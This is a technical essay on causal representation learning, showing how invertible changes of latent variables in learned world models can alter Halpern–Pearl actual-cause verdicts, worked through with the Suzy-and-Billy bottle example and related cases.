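# Identifiability of causal variables in learned latent world models, and what it means for actual-causation verdicts

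## Background: latent world models, actual causes and identifiability

A latent world model is a neural network that compresses observations, usually images, into a short list of internal variables and predicts how those variables will change, often given an action. Engineers build such models so that an AI agent can compare actions before taking one. Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies under what conditions the internal variables must match the variables that generated the observations. Actual causation, which both philosophers and computer scientists study, concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

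Identifiability matters for actual causation when an investigator uses an agent's internal model to find out whether the agent's action caused an event. This question may not have one answer. Under the most prominent definition of an actual cause, the verdict depends on a set of variables and the equations that connect them. Nobody chose the variables in a learned model, and another training run on the same data might have produced different ones. If those variables would reverse the verdict, the investigator has learned only about the training run.

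Some proposals for safer AI agents depend on verdicts similar to this one. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on AI systems that change the world as little as possible, treats an action as low-impact if it made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Judging this requires a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts the action's effects. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies definitions of actual causation to teams of agents to identify whose actions caused a particular event. Each definition takes as input a finished causal model and the background conditions of the case. An agent that learned its model from pixels does not provide this input, or at least none that anyone has checked.

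### Latent world models

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes a robot learning to act on a tabletop that holds a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The robot receives camera images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, few of which matter individually. An encoder turns the image into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers that ideally includes information such as the positions of each block and the gripper. A transition model takes the latent state and an action ("push the red block left") and computes the next latent state. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has all of these parts and another that predicts reward. Other systems have no decoder and learn by predicting their own future latent states.

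Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the set-up in a few symbols. The environment has a state s, which the agent never observes directly. An action a changes it to f(s, a), and the observation is x = g(s). The function g, which turns true variables into pixels, is the mixing function. The model consists of an encoder h, which works from the observations and actions so far, and a learned transition f̂. Write r for the combined map from true states to latent states, first g and then h. A model is faithful, in their terminology, when two conditions hold:

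- Predicting in the latent space agrees with letting the world run and then encoding: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action.
- The map r never sends two different states to the same latent state, so the encoding loses nothing.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3 and two other current systems on three deliberately simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that none solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. Even a perfectly faithful model need not contain the right variables, because any invertible function φ on its latent space gives another faithful model. The new model applies φ after the encoder, and its transition undoes φ, applies f̂, and applies φ again. The new map from states to latents is φ(r(s)), which still merges no two states. The new prediction is φ(f̂(r(s), a)) = φ(r(f(s, a))), which is the new encoding of the next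 state, so both conditions still hold. But φ could replace the two blocks' positions with their sum and difference, and then no latent number would stand for either block.

The usual training objective does not help here, because it rewards predicting what happens next, whether or not the model identifies what the action caused. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) demonstrates this in a synthetic system with four objects in a ring, each able to affect its neighbour, and three nuisance variables that played no part in the dynamics but correlated strongly with the action in the training data. One model, which had to route each action into a single latent slot, picked a nuisance slot in every test case. After Resani and Shi added training on pairs of simulator runs that differed only in the action, the model picked the right object in 99.95% of cases. Prediction error did not reveal such failures,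 and the model with the lowest error had no representation of where an action enters. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure in planning, where a latent space trained for prediction did not line up with the targets of actions, and treating its variables as intervention targets made results worse.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses "causal world model" to mean an internal variable that affects the network's own output. For example, fixing one neuron in a text model at zero makes the generated review negative. These causes are inside the network, whereas the question about the robot concerns causes among the objects on the table. A network could in principle have either kind of causal structure without the other.

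### Structural causal models and interventions

The standard formal language for causes is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and from background conditions. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write each equation as X := f(PA, U), where PA stands for the direct causes of X (its "parents") and U for the background conditions, which the model leaves unexplained. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a program. If X := U + Y, then changing Y changes X, but changing X does not change Y. If the arrows never form a loop, the background conditions together determine the value of every variable. A complete setting of the background conditions is called a context and describes one particular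 occasion.

An intervention changes an equation in a causal model. For example, a street lamp might switch on when a sensor reads below some level of daylight. An electrician who wires the lamp permanently on performs a perfect intervention: the lamp's equation becomes a constant, so the lamp no longer depends on daylight. An electrician who raises the sensor's threshold performs a soft intervention, because the lamp still responds to daylight but in a different way. The two kinds of intervention provide different evidence about what the variables are.

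Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such systems into three levels:

- Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, as a symptom tells a doctor about a disease.
- Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, as when a patient wonders whether taking aspirin will cure a headache.
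- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a past occasion had something been different, as when the headache is gone and the patient wonders whether it was the aspirin.

Answering a question at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. We cannot work out what doubling a price would do from sales records alone, because customers react to the new price. We also cannot answer counterfactual questions from experiments alone, because we cannot rerun the same day without the drug for patients who received it. Pearl puts "Was it X that caused Y?" on the third, counterfactual level, so questions of actual causation have the same problem. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual ones look back at past events. An agent may therefore plan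 well without ever having needed to answer counterfactual questions correctly.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that a complete structural causal model determines the answers at all three levels. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable in question, and recompute everything downstream with the background conditions unchanged. The survey *World Models* (2026) applies these steps to latent models, where the first step is to infer a latent state and the unobserved randomness from a recorded trajectory. The survey identifies as the weak point that several latent configurations may explain the same observations, so the counterfactual's reliability depends both on how well the learned representation predicts and on whether the data uniquely determine it.

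### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The but-for test is the oldest counterfactual test for a cause and still the usual one in law. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. It fails in cases like the field's stock example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone says that her throw broke it and Billy's did not.

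Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it, and "actual cause" without further qualification refers here to his modified version. Take a structural causal model M, a context u and an outcome φ. The event X = x, where X may be one variable or several together, is an actual cause of φ in M and u if three conditions hold:

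- AC1: in context u, both X = x and φ actually happen.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value would make φ fail to happen.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out events that didn't happen. AC3 excludes irrelevant details; without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test, except that some variables may be held fixed at their actual values while X changes. The set W of variables held fixed, together with their values, is the witness (Halpern also includes x′ in the witness). If W is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, accordingly describe an actual cause as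 a but-for cause conditional on some fact that is true in the actual world.

The model for the bottle has five variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The context decides who throws. The other equations are:

- SH := ST
- BH := BT and not SH
- BS := SH or BH

The second equation encodes that Suzy's rock arrives first. The table gives the value of every variable when both children throw and under the changes that matter for the two verdicts.

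| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0, hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it. Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we may hold BH at its actual value of 0. With BH held at 0 and ST set to 0, the bottle does not shatter. ST = 1 is therefore an actual cause of BS = 1, with witness BH = 0. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, and AC3 holds because a single variable has no nonempty proper subset.

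No such witness exists for Billy's throw. If we set BT to 0 and freeze any selection of ST, SH and BH at their actual values, SH still equals 1, whether it is frozen or computed from ST = 1, and the bottle shatters. Billy's throw would matter only if SH were held at 0, which Halpern and Pass point out the definition forbids, because SH was actually 1. So BT = 1 is not a cause. It is not part of a joint cause either. Any set of variables that could be changed to prevent the shattering must include ST or SH, and each of those is already a cause by itself, so adding BT violates minimality.

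This depends on having BH in the model. Halpern also considers a version with only three variables and the equation BS := ST or BT, in which the two throws play identical roles. Neither throw is a cause alone, because the other is enough to break the bottle and freezing variables doesn't change that. The two throws together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Both models correctly predict whether the bottle breaks for every combination of throws, but their causal verdicts on Suzy's throw and Billy's throw differ.

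Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude from the example that, in general, arguing that one event rather than another was the cause requires a variable whose value differs between the two possibilities. Lawyers use such a variable when they show that a bullet entered from the left and so came from one gun and not the other. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the equations objective in the sense that, once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe interventions on them. But they write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables."

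The choice of definition can also change a verdict. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The two earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival because they allow an analyst to suppose that the poison is present. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's decision. All three definitions agree whenever the but-for test succeeds. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that his definition is the right one. Using one definition throughout at least prevents differences between definitions from being mistaken for differences between models.

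### Where the variables come from

Now put the tabletop robot in Suzy's place. The gripper pushes the red block, which knocks a glass to the floor. The blue block was already sliding towards the glass and would have knocked it down a moment later. To show that the push caused the fall, one has to take away the push while holding "the blue block hits the glass" at its actual value, which is false. An engineer writing the model by hand would include that variable without much thought. A latent world model may have no variable for it, or may have one that combines it with something else, and freezing a combination is a different operation from freezing the thing itself. (Recoding the rock-throwing example in this way can change who counts as a cause.)

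Traditional causal inference rarely faced this problem because people supplied the variables. An epidemiologist, for example, starts with a column for smoking and a column for cancer. Schölkopf and colleagues observed in 2021 that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given, whereas machine learning typically starts from raw data such as pixels, which are not useful candidates for causes. They called the task of discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations "causal representation learning" and described it as a central problem for AI and causality. The mathematical groundwork is older and comes largely from nonlinear independent component analysis, a field of statistics concerned with undoing an unknown mixing function to recover the separate sources behind a signal.

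### Identifiability

Identifiability concerns whether such a recovery is possible in principle, given unlimited data. Kori and Russo define it for world models, first in a strict form. Their definition assumes a class of candidate models and a data regime, such as passive video or video with a record of the robot's actions. Each candidate W implies a probability distribution over the data that this regime would produce. The class is strongly identifiable if any two candidates that imply the same distribution are the same model: P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ = W₂.

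That requirement is nearly always too strict. Suppose one model stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another does the reverse. If each model matches every action to the correct slot, the two differ only in slot order, so they make identical predictions and lead to identical decisions. Kori and Russo therefore weaken the requirement by using an equivalence relation ~, which counts two models as equivalent if they differ only by transformations that preserve what matters about the world they describe. The class is identifiable up to ~ if P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ ~ W₂.

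The meaning of an identifiability result therefore depends on which of two kinds of transformation the relation allows. A relabelling reorders the variables and transforms each one separately and invertibly. If the red block is at position 3 and the blue block at 5, a relabelled model might list (5, 3), or (50, 30) after a change of units. A mixing is an invertible transformation in which at least one new variable combines several old ones. An example is the sum and difference of the positions, (8, −2), where each number depends on both blocks. Both kinds of transformation preserve all the information, so a decoder could reproduce the image from either set of variables.

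Published guarantees differ in how precisely they identify the latent state. Kori and Russo list known results in which one set of assumptions identifies it only up to an invertible affine map, which can mix variables, while stronger assumptions narrow the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting. The impossibility theorems show that passive observation identifies far less without such assumptions. Kori and Russo argue that the right target is the weakest equivalence that still serves the purpose at hand, whether that is prediction, intervention or decision-making. Their argument is convincing, but an equivalence that is harmless for prediction can be harmful for an actual-causation verdict that depends on holding one particular variable fixed, so its safety for such verdicts must be proved separately.

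### Determinate verdicts

Here, an actual-cause verdict is determinate if all models compatible with the data and the stated assumptions agree on it. Models with different variables can agree or disagree on a verdict only if it concerns the same events in each. One can ensure this by specifying the candidate cause and the outcome independently of the models (the robot issued this command, the glass ended up on the floor) and then expressing both in each model's variables.

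If a class of models is identifiable up to ~, and a verdict is the same in all models that are equivalent under ~, then the verdict is determinate, because any two models that fit the data are equivalent and so give the same verdict. The second condition is necessary. If two models that fit the data equally well are equivalent under ~ but give different verdicts, identifiability up to ~ does not make the verdict determinate. The converse fails, because a verdict can be determinate when much of the model is not. For example, if all models that fit the data agree that the glass would have stayed on the table without the push, then the push passes the but-for test in all of them and is therefore a cause with an empty witness, however much the models disagree about the other variables. The hard cases are those like Suzy's, in which the witness is nonempty.

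The data may leave three things about a model undetermined, and each can affect the actual-causation verdict. The first is the model's variables. Two models may both fit the data even though one has a separate variable for each block and the other has variables that mix several blocks.

The causal graph may remain undetermined even when the variables are known. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects X₃, and the same chain with both arrows reversed. Both chains imply that X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂, so this independence alone cannot distinguish them. But in the reversed chain, changing X₁ changes nothing else, so X₁'s value could not have caused X₃'s value.

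The equations are the last part of the model to identify. Even when the variables and the graph are settled, different combinations of functions and background conditions can produce the same probabilities. A causal graph with its probabilities is enough to predict the results of interventions, but Schölkopf and colleagues note that only the full structural model supports counterfactuals. Two sets of equations can therefore imply the same outcome statistics for every experiment but different answers to whether this glass, on this occasion, would have fallen anyway.

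## Which changes of variables alter an actual-cause verdict

If two latent world models fit the same data and an invertible function converts the variables of one into those of the other, whether they give the same actual-cause verdict depends on that function. The bottle example tests this well because the verdict on Suzy's throw requires holding BH at its actual value. In most of what follows, the candidate causes and the outcome are observable, and only the variables between them change.

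### Relabelling preserves every verdict

Let a model M have variables V₁, …, Vₙ with equations Vᵢ := fᵢ(V, u), where u is the context. A relabelling h replaces each Vᵢ with V′ᵢ = hᵢ(Vᵢ), where every hᵢ is invertible. Reordering the variables does not affect the argument. The relabelled model M′ has equations V′ᵢ := hᵢ(fᵢ(h⁻¹(V′), u)), each of which decodes its inputs, applies the old equation and encodes the result.

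- Solutions correspond. If the values v satisfy every equation of M in context u, then h(v) satisfies every equation of M′, because decoding h(v) gives v, the old equation returns vᵢ, and encoding gives hᵢ(vᵢ). The reverse holds because h is invertible.
- Interventions correspond. Setting Vᵢ to c replaces its equation by the constant c, and setting V′ᵢ to hᵢ(c) replaces the matching equation by the constant hᵢ(c). The second altered model is the relabelled version of the first, so their solutions correspond too.
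- Witnesses correspond. If the variables in W have actual values w in M, their relabelled versions have actual values h(w) in M′. Setting X to x′ while holding W at w therefore prevents the outcome in M exactly when the translated changes prevent it in M′.

AC1 carries over because actual values correspond, AC2 because witnesses correspond, and AC3 because each part of X has a counterpart. An event is therefore an actual cause in M if and only if its translation is one in M′. For example, if we replace BH with BM = 1 − BH, "Billy's rock misses", the witness BH = 0 becomes BM = 1, and Suzy's throw is still the cause.

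The same is true of the two earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, because all three definitions rely only on causal formulas, which are statements of the form "if these variables had these values, φ would hold". *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) proves that two models with the same variables satisfy the same causal formulas if and only if they have the same outcomes under every intervention, and M and M′ do once we translate the names.

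The proof requires each transformation to be invertible. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who hear orders from a sergeant and a major, and who obey the major if the orders conflict. A variable with only the values "order to march" and "no order" cannot represent this rule, which needs a third value for some other order. A latent variable that merges two of these three values is not an invertible transformation of the original, so the proof does not apply to it.

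Some accounts of actual causation also rank situations by how normal they are, and changes of variables need more care under these accounts. Halpern and Hitchcock motivate the ranking with an example about an assassin and a bodyguard. The victim survives if the assassin doesn't poison the coffee or the bodyguard adds an antidote, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes or someone drops a match. The two cases have the same equations up to relabelling, so no definition that uses only the equations can separate them. Yet most people accept the lightning as a cause of the fire and reject the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore let an alternative situation count only if it is at least as normal as what happened. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

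With such a ranking, relabelling preserves the verdict only if the ranking follows the events rather than the numbers that encode them. The rule "0 is the default value" fails this condition because relabelling turns BH = 0 into BM = 1. A ranking based on how often events occur would meet it, and an engineer could estimate those frequencies from the training data. But Halpern and Hitchcock's sources of normality also include moral judgements and institutional policies. In an experiment they cite, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and people were more likely to attribute causality to a professor who took one. A video of the department would show who takes pens, but might not show who is allowed to.

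### Mixing two variables demotes Suzy's throw

Now keep ST, BT, SH and BS, but replace BH by H′ = SH xor BH, which equals 1 when exactly one rock hits the bottle. This loses no information, because BH = SH xor H′. The new equations follow from the old ones:

- If SH = 1, Billy's rock finds no intact bottle, so BH = 0 and H′ = 1. If SH = 0, then BH = BT, so H′ = BT. Together these give H′ := SH or BT.
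- The old equation for the bottle was BS := SH or BH. If SH = 1, the bottle shatters. If SH = 0, then BH = H′. This gives BS := SH or H′.

The last two columns of the table compute the state of the bottle from the old variables and from the new ones.

| ST | BT | SH | BH | H′ | SH or BH | SH or H′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
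| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models give the same results for every combination of throws. They also give the same results for experiments on Suzy's rock in flight. If someone sets SH to 0 or 1, the bottle shatters in both models when SH = 1 or BT = 1.

They disagree about the cause. When both children throw, all five variables in the recoded model equal 1. If we set ST to 0, then SH becomes 0, but BT keeps H′ at 1 and the bottle still shatters. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this, because those values are all 1 and the equations contain only "or", so holding a variable at 1 can't stop the bottle from shattering. ST = 1 therefore has no witness and is not a cause, and the same argument applies to BT = 1. Setting both throws to 0 makes every variable 0 and leaves the bottle whole, so the two throws together are an actual cause and each is only part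 of it. The three-variable model gives the same verdicts, even though the recoded model has five variables and all the information of the original.

In the original model, we can make Billy's rock miss by setting BH to 0, but in the recoded model a miss is the relation H′ = SH, which we can't impose by fixing H′ at one value. To preserve that relation while taking away Suzy's throw, we would have to let H′ fall to 0 together with SH, but the modified definition only lets us hold H′ at its actual value, 1. Holding BH at 0 in the old model therefore corresponds to a soft intervention in the new one, which replaces H′ := SH or BT with H′ := SH. Similarly, holding H′ at 1 in the new model corresponds to the rule BH := not SH in the old one, under which Billy's rock hits whenever Suzy's doesn't, even if Billy never threw it.

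The two earlier definitions also have this problem. They let an analyst suppose that Suzy did not throw, but they require Billy's throw to shatter the bottle even when other variables return to their actual values. In the original model, Billy's throw fails this condition because returning BH to 0 leaves the bottle intact. In the recoded model, H′ returns to 1 and the bottle shatters, so Billy's throw meets the condition. The recoding therefore makes Billy's throw a cause, while Suzy's throw remains one.

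### Mixing can also create a cause

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) discusses an example from Ned Hall in which a change of variables adds a cause. The context sets A and D to 1, and the equations are B := A and E := D. Here D = 1 causes E = 1 and does not affect B. The change of variables replaces A with X, which is 1 when A and D agree, and the context now sets X directly. B is then 1 exactly when X = D. Setting D to 0 while X stays at 1 makes B = 0, so D = 1 is now a cause of B = 1.

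Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that each model fits a different story. In the first, Alice finds out which party Betty prefers and David finds out which party Edward prefers, so David's report has no effect on Betty's record. In the second, nobody asks Betty. An acquaintance reveals only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party, and a clerk works out Betty's preference from David's report about Edward, so David's report helps to cause Betty's record. I think Halpern's reply is right about people who choose a model to fit a story, but it doesn't help with a learned model, because the investigator is still trying to find out which story is true.

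An experiment on D would distinguish Hall's two models, because B changes with D only in the second. Such experiments cannot rule out a slightly different mixture. Suppose a robot presses a button that lights a lamp, and at the same moment a gust of wind knocks a glass off a shelf. Let A be the robot's action, U the background condition that makes the glass fall, P := A the lamp, G := U the fall, and Y := G a camera's record of the fall. Pressing the button is not a cause of Y = 1, because no variable on the path from U to Y depends on A.

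Replacing G with R = P xor G changes the equations to R := P xor U and Y := P xor R. Y equals U under either action, so the recoded model correctly predicts that the button makes no difference to the glass. On this occasion A, P and G were all 1, and R was 0. If we hold R at 0 and set A to 0, the lamp stays dark (P = 0) and Y = 0 xor 0 = 0. By the modified definition, pressing the button therefore caused the glass to fall, with witness R = 0, and an investigator who relied on this model would blame the robot for a fall that the wind caused.

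### Variables known only as a block

Some identifiability results recover groups of variables rather than single ones. Kori and Russo list one that recovers each object's attributes only up to an affine map within that object, so an object's position and velocity may be mixed with each other but not with those of another object. Suppose the data identify SH and BH only as one joint variable J with four values. Its equation is J := (ST, BT and not ST), and the bottle shatters unless J = (0, 0).

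When both children throw, J = (1, 0), meaning that Suzy's rock hits and Billy's doesn't. Without Suzy's throw, J becomes (0, 1) and the bottle still shatters. Holding J at (1, 0) doesn't make the shattering depend on her throw, because that value already includes her rock hitting. So the two throws are again a cause only together. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the same problem with a cruder variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. They object that it has no value for both rocks hitting or neither, and that it rules out separate interventions on the two hits. J has values for all four cases but still doesn't give the verdict that Suzy's throw alone is a cause, so the problem comes from the missing interventions.

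This generalises. Holding a block fixed means holding all its members fixed. A single candidate cause outside the blocks therefore counts as a cause in the block model exactly when the detailed model has a witness that contains each block either entirely or not at all. Merging variables in this way can remove a single-variable cause but can never create one. (It can create joint causes, because a joint cause must have no smaller part that is already a cause.)

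Whether Suzy's throw still counts as the cause depends on which facts share a block. Suppose BH shares a block with the fact that Billy's rock is in the air. If we hold the whole block at its actual value, "in the air, no hit", and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is still the cause. Problems arise when a fact we need to hold fixed shares a block with one we need to change. In Kori and Russo's scheme, an object's own block can include its contact state, while separate blocks describe relations between pairs of objects. The two hits are therefore in different blocks if the network stores each as a relation between one rock and the bottle, but in the same block if it stores both in the bottle's contact state.

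Merging variables sometimes improves a verdict. In an example from Halpern, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival. If two variables record "took the left track" and "took the right track", we can hold the first at its actual value, false, and undo the flip. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. The single variable gives the more sensible answer because it rules out a train on neither track.

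### Merging as causal abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, study when a simpler model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. They warn against merging X, Y and Z into their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also ask which interventions on the detailed model have a counterpart in the simpler one. In one example, 99 voters form three groups, and the simpler model records only each group's total. Setting the votes of a whole group corresponds to setting its total, but it is unclear what setting one person's vote should correspond to.

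Their formal test translates all the detailed states that an intervention leaves possible into the simpler model. The intervention has a counterpart only if the translated states are exactly those that some intervention in the simpler model leaves possible. Setting BH to 0 leaves J at either (0, 0) or (1, 0), but an intervention on J fixes it at one value, so Suzy's witness has no counterpart. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such cases as partial interventions on a merged variable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the same reason, that a variable merging X₁ and X₂ would still depend on X₂ after an intervention on X₁ alone.

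Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction requires every intervention in the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. The xor recoding fails this test because setting H′ to 1 leaves two possibilities, a hit by Suzy's rock alone or by Billy's alone, and no setting of SH and BH leaves exactly those two. The block model passes and even satisfies their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the simpler model summarises a separate group of detailed variables. Yet it gives a different verdict on Suzy's throw, so a simpler model can correctly predict the effects of every intervention it contains and still miss an actual cause.

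Beckers and Halpern left applying actual causation across models to future work. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) later defined when two models with different variables are equivalent, noting that different models can lead to "widely divergent conclusions". The definition compares models on the variables they share, and Beckers left more general mappings between variables to later work. Two trained networks may share no latent variables, so comparing them requires a more general mapping.

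The number of variables can also change the verdict, and in a latent world model that number is partly an engineering choice. Halpern calls one model a conservative extension of another if it adds variables without changing how the old ones respond to any setting of each other. The five-variable bottle model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one. Every causal formula about the old variables keeps its truth value, but the verdict on Suzy's throw changes because the witness in AC2 can include the new variables. Using the 2005 definition, Halpern constructs an endless series of conservative extensions in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one.

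Adding a variable can also change the verdict under the modified definition. Suppose A = 1, and B = 1 regardless of the value of A. Add a variable N := A, and let B be 0 only if A = 0 and N = 1. Unless we intervene on N, it always equals A, so B is still always 1. But if we hold N at its actual value of 1 and set A to 0, then B = 0, so A = 1 now counts as a cause of B = 1.

Halpern shows that adding variables does not turn a single event that is not a cause into a cause if we treat any violation of an added variable's equation as abnormal and exclude abnormal alternatives. He admits this is a strong assumption. Combined with the modified definition, the assumption would also exclude the witness for Suzy's throw, in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and Billy's rock still fails to hit.

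Verdicts in cases of overdetermination are just as sensitive to the choice of variables. In the forest fire example, lightning and a dropped match would each be enough to start the fire, and with no further variables, only the two together are a cause. Halpern adds a variable for "the match alone started the fire", which is 0 because lightning also struck. Holding it at 0 makes the lightning a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. By symmetry, adding "the lightning alone started the fire" instead would make the match the only cause. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, since a modeller who adds such a variable presumably cares about the mechanism it describes. This defence does not apply to a learned model, because nobody chose its variables for that purpose.

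### When the cause is a latent variable

So far the candidate causes have been observable. Now suppose the context sets two latent variables, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, which might measure heat and humidity. An alarm sounds if z₁ exceeds 1. Lowering z₁ to 0 would silence the alarm, so z₁ = 2 is a but-for cause. The alarm's equation doesn't include z₂, so z₂ is a bystander.

Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

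- w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
- w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables w₁ and w₂ both equal √2. Since z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, the alarm sounds if w₁ + w₂ exceeds √2. Setting either variable to −√2 while holding the other fixed makes the sum 0 and silences the alarm, so both are but-for causes. Each change also moves the bystander z₂ from 0, to −2 when w₁ changes and to 2 when w₂ changes.

The original verdict has no direct translation, because the event z₁ = 2 becomes w₁ + w₂ = 2√2. This is a relation between variables, and under the Halpern–Pearl definitions a cause must consist of variables taking particular values. An outcome, however, may be any logical combination of such events, so we can express an outcome spread over several latent variables if we know how the model mixes them. We do not know which combination to write down if we know the variables only up to an unknown rotation.

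Some results in Kori and Russo's list identify the latent variables only up to an invertible affine map, such as a rotation. After a rotation, the same actions remain best for a planner as long as the transitions, actions and utilities change together with the state, but an investigator asking whether heat or humidity set off the alarm gets a different answer.

Even a one-degree rotation can change the verdict. The second new variable is then almost entirely z₂, but setting it to about 57 would still silence the alarm, so it is a but-for cause unless the model excludes such extreme values. The definition does not include degrees of causation, so nearly separating the variables preserves the verdict only if their ranges are limited.

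### What no recoding changes

Let A be an observable action and Y an observable outcome. Let Yₐ(u) be the value Y takes in context u if we set the action to a and hold nothing else fixed. Suppose a recoding leaves A and Y unchanged and replaces the latent variables with an invertible function of them, and that the new equations give the correctly translated latent values for every action in every context. Since Y is not translated, Yₐ(u) must be the same in both models. Whether the outcome would have differed under another action therefore does not depend on how the latent variables are coded.

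The xor recoding, the block J and the lamp example all meet these conditions. Hall's example does not, because its second model gives a different value of B when D changes. The argument also assumes that both models describe the same context, and models can agree on outcome statistics without doing so.

If the candidate cause is a single action and another action would have prevented the outcome, the action taken is therefore a but-for cause, and so an actual cause, in every such recoding. If the candidate consists of several actions, a recoding can still change whether it is minimal, as it did for the pair of throws.

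If the outcome would have happened regardless of the action, the but-for test fails in every coding, and the verdict depends on which variables are available as witnesses. Preemption and overdetermination are familiar cases, but in the lamp example even an action with no influence on the outcome can count as a cause. For single observable actions and observable outcomes, recoding creates indeterminacy only when the outcome would have happened anyway. If the cause or the effect is latent, recoding can also change the result of the but-for test, as in the alarm example.

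In the tabletop case, the blue block would have knocked the glass down anyway. The investigator therefore needs a variable for "the blue block hits the glass" that does not also contain the effects of the push. Every candidate model must also give the same prediction for what would happen if that variable were held fixed.

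## What passive observation cannot recover

Without further assumptions, training data from passive observation, such as camera images of a scene in which no one intervenes, does not rule out the recoded models above, so an investigator cannot ignore them. A version of this result dates from 1952.

### Linear mixtures

The theory comes from independent component analysis, which assumes observations x = g(s), where the sources s₁, …, sₙ vary independently and g is an unknown mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of a party where several microphones each record a different mixture of the guests' voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices.

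If each microphone records a weighted sum of independent voices, the voices can be separated as long as at most one has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, though their order and volume may change. Two independent sources that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which one coordinate can be extreme only if the other is near the middle. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and an algorithm that looks for independent components can reject them. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance instead form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the algorithm cannot tell which coordinates are the original sources.

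Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that many deep generative models assume this kind of Gaussian latent variable. These models would therefore have the rotation problem even if their mixing were linear.

### Nonlinear mixtures

A camera image is a nonlinear function of block positions, so world models need the nonlinear theory. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, infinitely many sets of independent components can always explain the data. These sets differ by more than the order and scale of their components.

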